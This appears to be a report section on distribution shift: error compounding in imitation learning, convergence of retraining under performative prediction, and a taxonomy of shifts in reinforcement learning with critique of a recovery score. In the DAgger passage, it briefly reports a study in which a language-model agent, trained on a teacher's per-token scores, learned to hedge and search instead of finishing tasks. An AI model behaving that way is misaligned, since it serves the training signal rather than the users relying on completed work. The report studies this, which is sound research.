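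Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder still because a learner never matches them exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the error of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances normally die out. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, 100 steps multiply it by almost 14,000. Their proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish from the recordings, although the actions that stabilise one destabilise the other. In a simulation of such a system, taking no action eventually worked better than every learned policy.

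This growth is a worst case, and it did not appear in Foster and colleagues' walker, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues found that committing to several actions at a time reduced the problem. Expert recordings that vary enough around the usual path also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

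According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes it hard for human experts to give good corrections. Some variants let the person decide when to take over, but long stretches of expert control can again move the data away from the states the learner would reach.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to language models that carry out tasks over many turns. A capable teacher may not be enough for such models. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), when the teacher took over at the turns where it and the student disagreed most, it finished the task more often than the student did from the same states, so the student's mistakes were often recoverable. But the training signal was the teacher's score for each next word or word part, and those scores did not discourage the student from hedging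 and searching instead of finishing.

### When predictions change the population

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions that influence their own targets *performative*. Let D(θ) be the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. Each retraining then fits the data that the previous model produced:

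θ_new = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_old)

A model is *stable* if retraining returns the same parameters. Whether repeated retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity s limits the effect of the model on the data. If the parameters move by r, the distribution moves by at most sr in Wasserstein distance.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
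- The strong convexity γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss.

If the current parameters are a distance r from the stable point, the data differ from the stable data by at most sr, which changes the gradient by at most sβr. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most sβr/γ. So each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most sβ/γ, and retraining converges if sβ < γ.

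At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance by a factor of about a thousand (2¹⁰). At a ratio of 0.9, ten rounds leave up to 35% of the distance, and a thousandfold reduction may take 66 rounds. These figures assume unlimited data in each round. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for retraining on finite samples requires a ratio below 0.5, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables.

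A stable model may not be the best one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, X is 1 or −1 and a model forecasts that an event has probability ½ + θX. The forecast is partly self-fulfilling, so the event's actual probability, with numbers chosen for this report, is ½ + 0.2X + 0.25θX.

| Model | θ | Forecast for X = 1 | Actual probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before anyone used forecasts | 0.20 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
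| Stable | 0.27 | 77% | 77% | 0.179 |
| Best | 0.40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right for the population it creates. The best model is overconfident, but its forecasts lower the error by pushing people towards more predictable outcomes. Retraining would replace this model, because less extreme forecasts fit the data it produces better. The loss also doesn't measure whether the people concerned are better off.

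Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best parameters differ by at most 2Ls/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound allows a large difference when L is large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which, for ratios between 0.5 and 1, retraining converges to the stable point even though it is the worst choice.

When the convergence condition fails, retraining may never converge. Suppose all drivers switch to another road when forecast congestion is ½ or more, and return when it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, although a constant forecast of ½ would have a lower squared error. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is missing, though it doesn't always fail when sβ is at least γ.

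Two later papers relax the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks because a loss such as squared error is convex in the predictions even when it is not in the parameters. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) retrains on the combined data from the last two rounds. This multiplies its version of the ratio by √3/2, so retraining can converge at ratios up to about 1.15.

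### Five sources of shift in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Every update to its policy changes which states it visits, so its data change even in a fixed environment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) does not count this as a distribution shift, because its definition requires a change in at least one of five components that generate the agent's experience. The paper tests a change in each component separately, in a simulated 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal.

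- **Initial states:** where an episode begins. The agent started on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
- **Observations:** what the agent perceives in a given state. Its view of the nearby cells shifted by one cell in both directions.
- **Policy implementation:** how software or hardware turns a learned policy into actions. The team rounded the scores that the agent uses to choose an action.
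- **Dynamics:** how the state changes after an action. The obstacles began to move by one cell per step.
- **Reward:** what the agent earns. The penalty for each movement rose from 0.0001 to 0.1, while the reward for reaching the goal and the penalty for hitting an obstacle both fell from 10 to 1.

The team tested three standard algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action and learns from stored experience, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy using recent experience. Each agent trained for 400 episodes, with one shift after episode 250. The table shows the success rate over the latest 50 episodes, averaged over five runs, at its lowest point after the shift and at the end of training. Before the shift, the mean success rate was 96% for DQN, 81% for A2C and 73% for PPO.

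| Component changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states | 29%, then 48% | 58%, then 81% | 33%, then 62% |
| Observations | 17%, then 61% | 33%, then 65% | 54%, then 90% |
| Policy implementation | 72%, then 77% | 76%, then 78% | 75%, then 83% |
| Dynamics | 66%, then 91% | 41%, then 44% | 29%, then 40% |
| Reward | 46%, then 68% | 53%, then 61% | 50%, then 62% |

The reward result shows that learning itself can cause the loss. The reward is not an input to the policy, so the change would not have affected an agent that stopped learning at episode 250. A lower success rate might not be a failure under the new reward, because a route of more than ten steps now loses more reward than reaching the goal provides.

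### Scoring the recovery

Wibowo and colleagues describe recovery with three measures. Let Z be performance on a scale from 0 to 1.

- **Recovery time** is the number of episodes from the shift until Z reaches a target, here 0.90, at or after its lowest point. It is 0 if no recovery was needed and 150, the length of the test, if Z never reaches the target. Unlike the definition used so far, it does not require Z to stay there.
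- **Recovery gain** G is Z at the end minus Z at its lowest point.
- **The shift adaptation score** combines these with the average performance before and after the shift:

score = √(A · Z_end) / (1 + (recovery time/150) · (1 − G) · (1 − Z_end))

A = Z_post + (Z_pre − Z_post) · (1 − Z_post)/(2 − Z_post)

Z_pre is the mean over the last 50 episodes before the shift, Z_post is the mean over the 150 episodes after it, and Z_end is the final value. After the obstacles began to move, DQN had an A of 0.84, a Z_end of 0.91, a G of 0.25 and a recovery time of 91 episodes, which gives a score of 0.84.

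| Component changed | DQN: time, score | A2C: time, score | PPO: time, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states | 131, 0.45 | 120, 0.72 | 88, 0.57 |
| Observations | 128, 0.53 | 123, 0.58 | 87, 0.73 |
| Policy implementation | 68, 0.76 | 60, 0.74 | 30, 0.78 |
| Dynamics | 91, 0.84 | 90, 0.45 | 84, 0.39 |
| Reward | 90, 0.66 | 78, 0.61 | 90, 0.54 |

The algorithms' ranking depends on what changes. DQN looks best and PPO worst when only moving obstacles are tested, and the order reverses when only a displaced view is tested. However, scores varied widely between runs, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

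The recovery times are harder to interpret. The 90% target is above the level A2C and PPO had reached before the shift, so they had to exceed their old performance to count as recovered. The averages also mix measured times with 0 for runs that needed no recovery and 150 for runs that never recovered. PPO's average of 30 episodes, for example, could come from four runs of the first kind and one of the second. The 50-episode average further delays measured recovery.

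The score is also flawed because a larger loss can raise it. If two agents both average 0.5 after the shift, but one averaged 0.9 before it and the other 0.5, A is 0.63 for the first and 0.50 for the second. The agent that lost more therefore scores higher if everything else is equal. A deeper low point also raises the recovery gain, which reduces the penalty for slow recovery. For these reasons, the success rates are safer to compare than the combined score.

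### Larger tests

A small grid with one strength of each change is weak evidence about robots or vehicles, and a single shift per run cannot reveal loss of plasticity. Larger benchmarks confirm that robustness depends on what changes. Wibowo and colleagues broke down results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark of visual changes, by component. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, strong colour changes, which they class as a change in initial states, lowered the success rate of a method called PIE-G from about 86% to 60%, and a strong change of camera view lowered it to 16%. Another method, SGQN, was hurt more by the colour changes, which lowered its success rate from about 89% to 32%, than by the new view, which lowered it to 51%.

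In Robust Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark, PPO controlled a simulated running robot. Random noise in its observations reduced the total reward by 84%, while noise with the same standard deviation in its actions, which counts as a change in dynamics, reduced it by 34%. However, the same amount of noise is not necessarily equally severe for observations and actions.

The agents in these larger tests did not learn after the change, so the results measure the initial loss but not recovery. Wibowo and colleagues found no earlier study that changed each of the five components separately in one environment while the agents kept learning.
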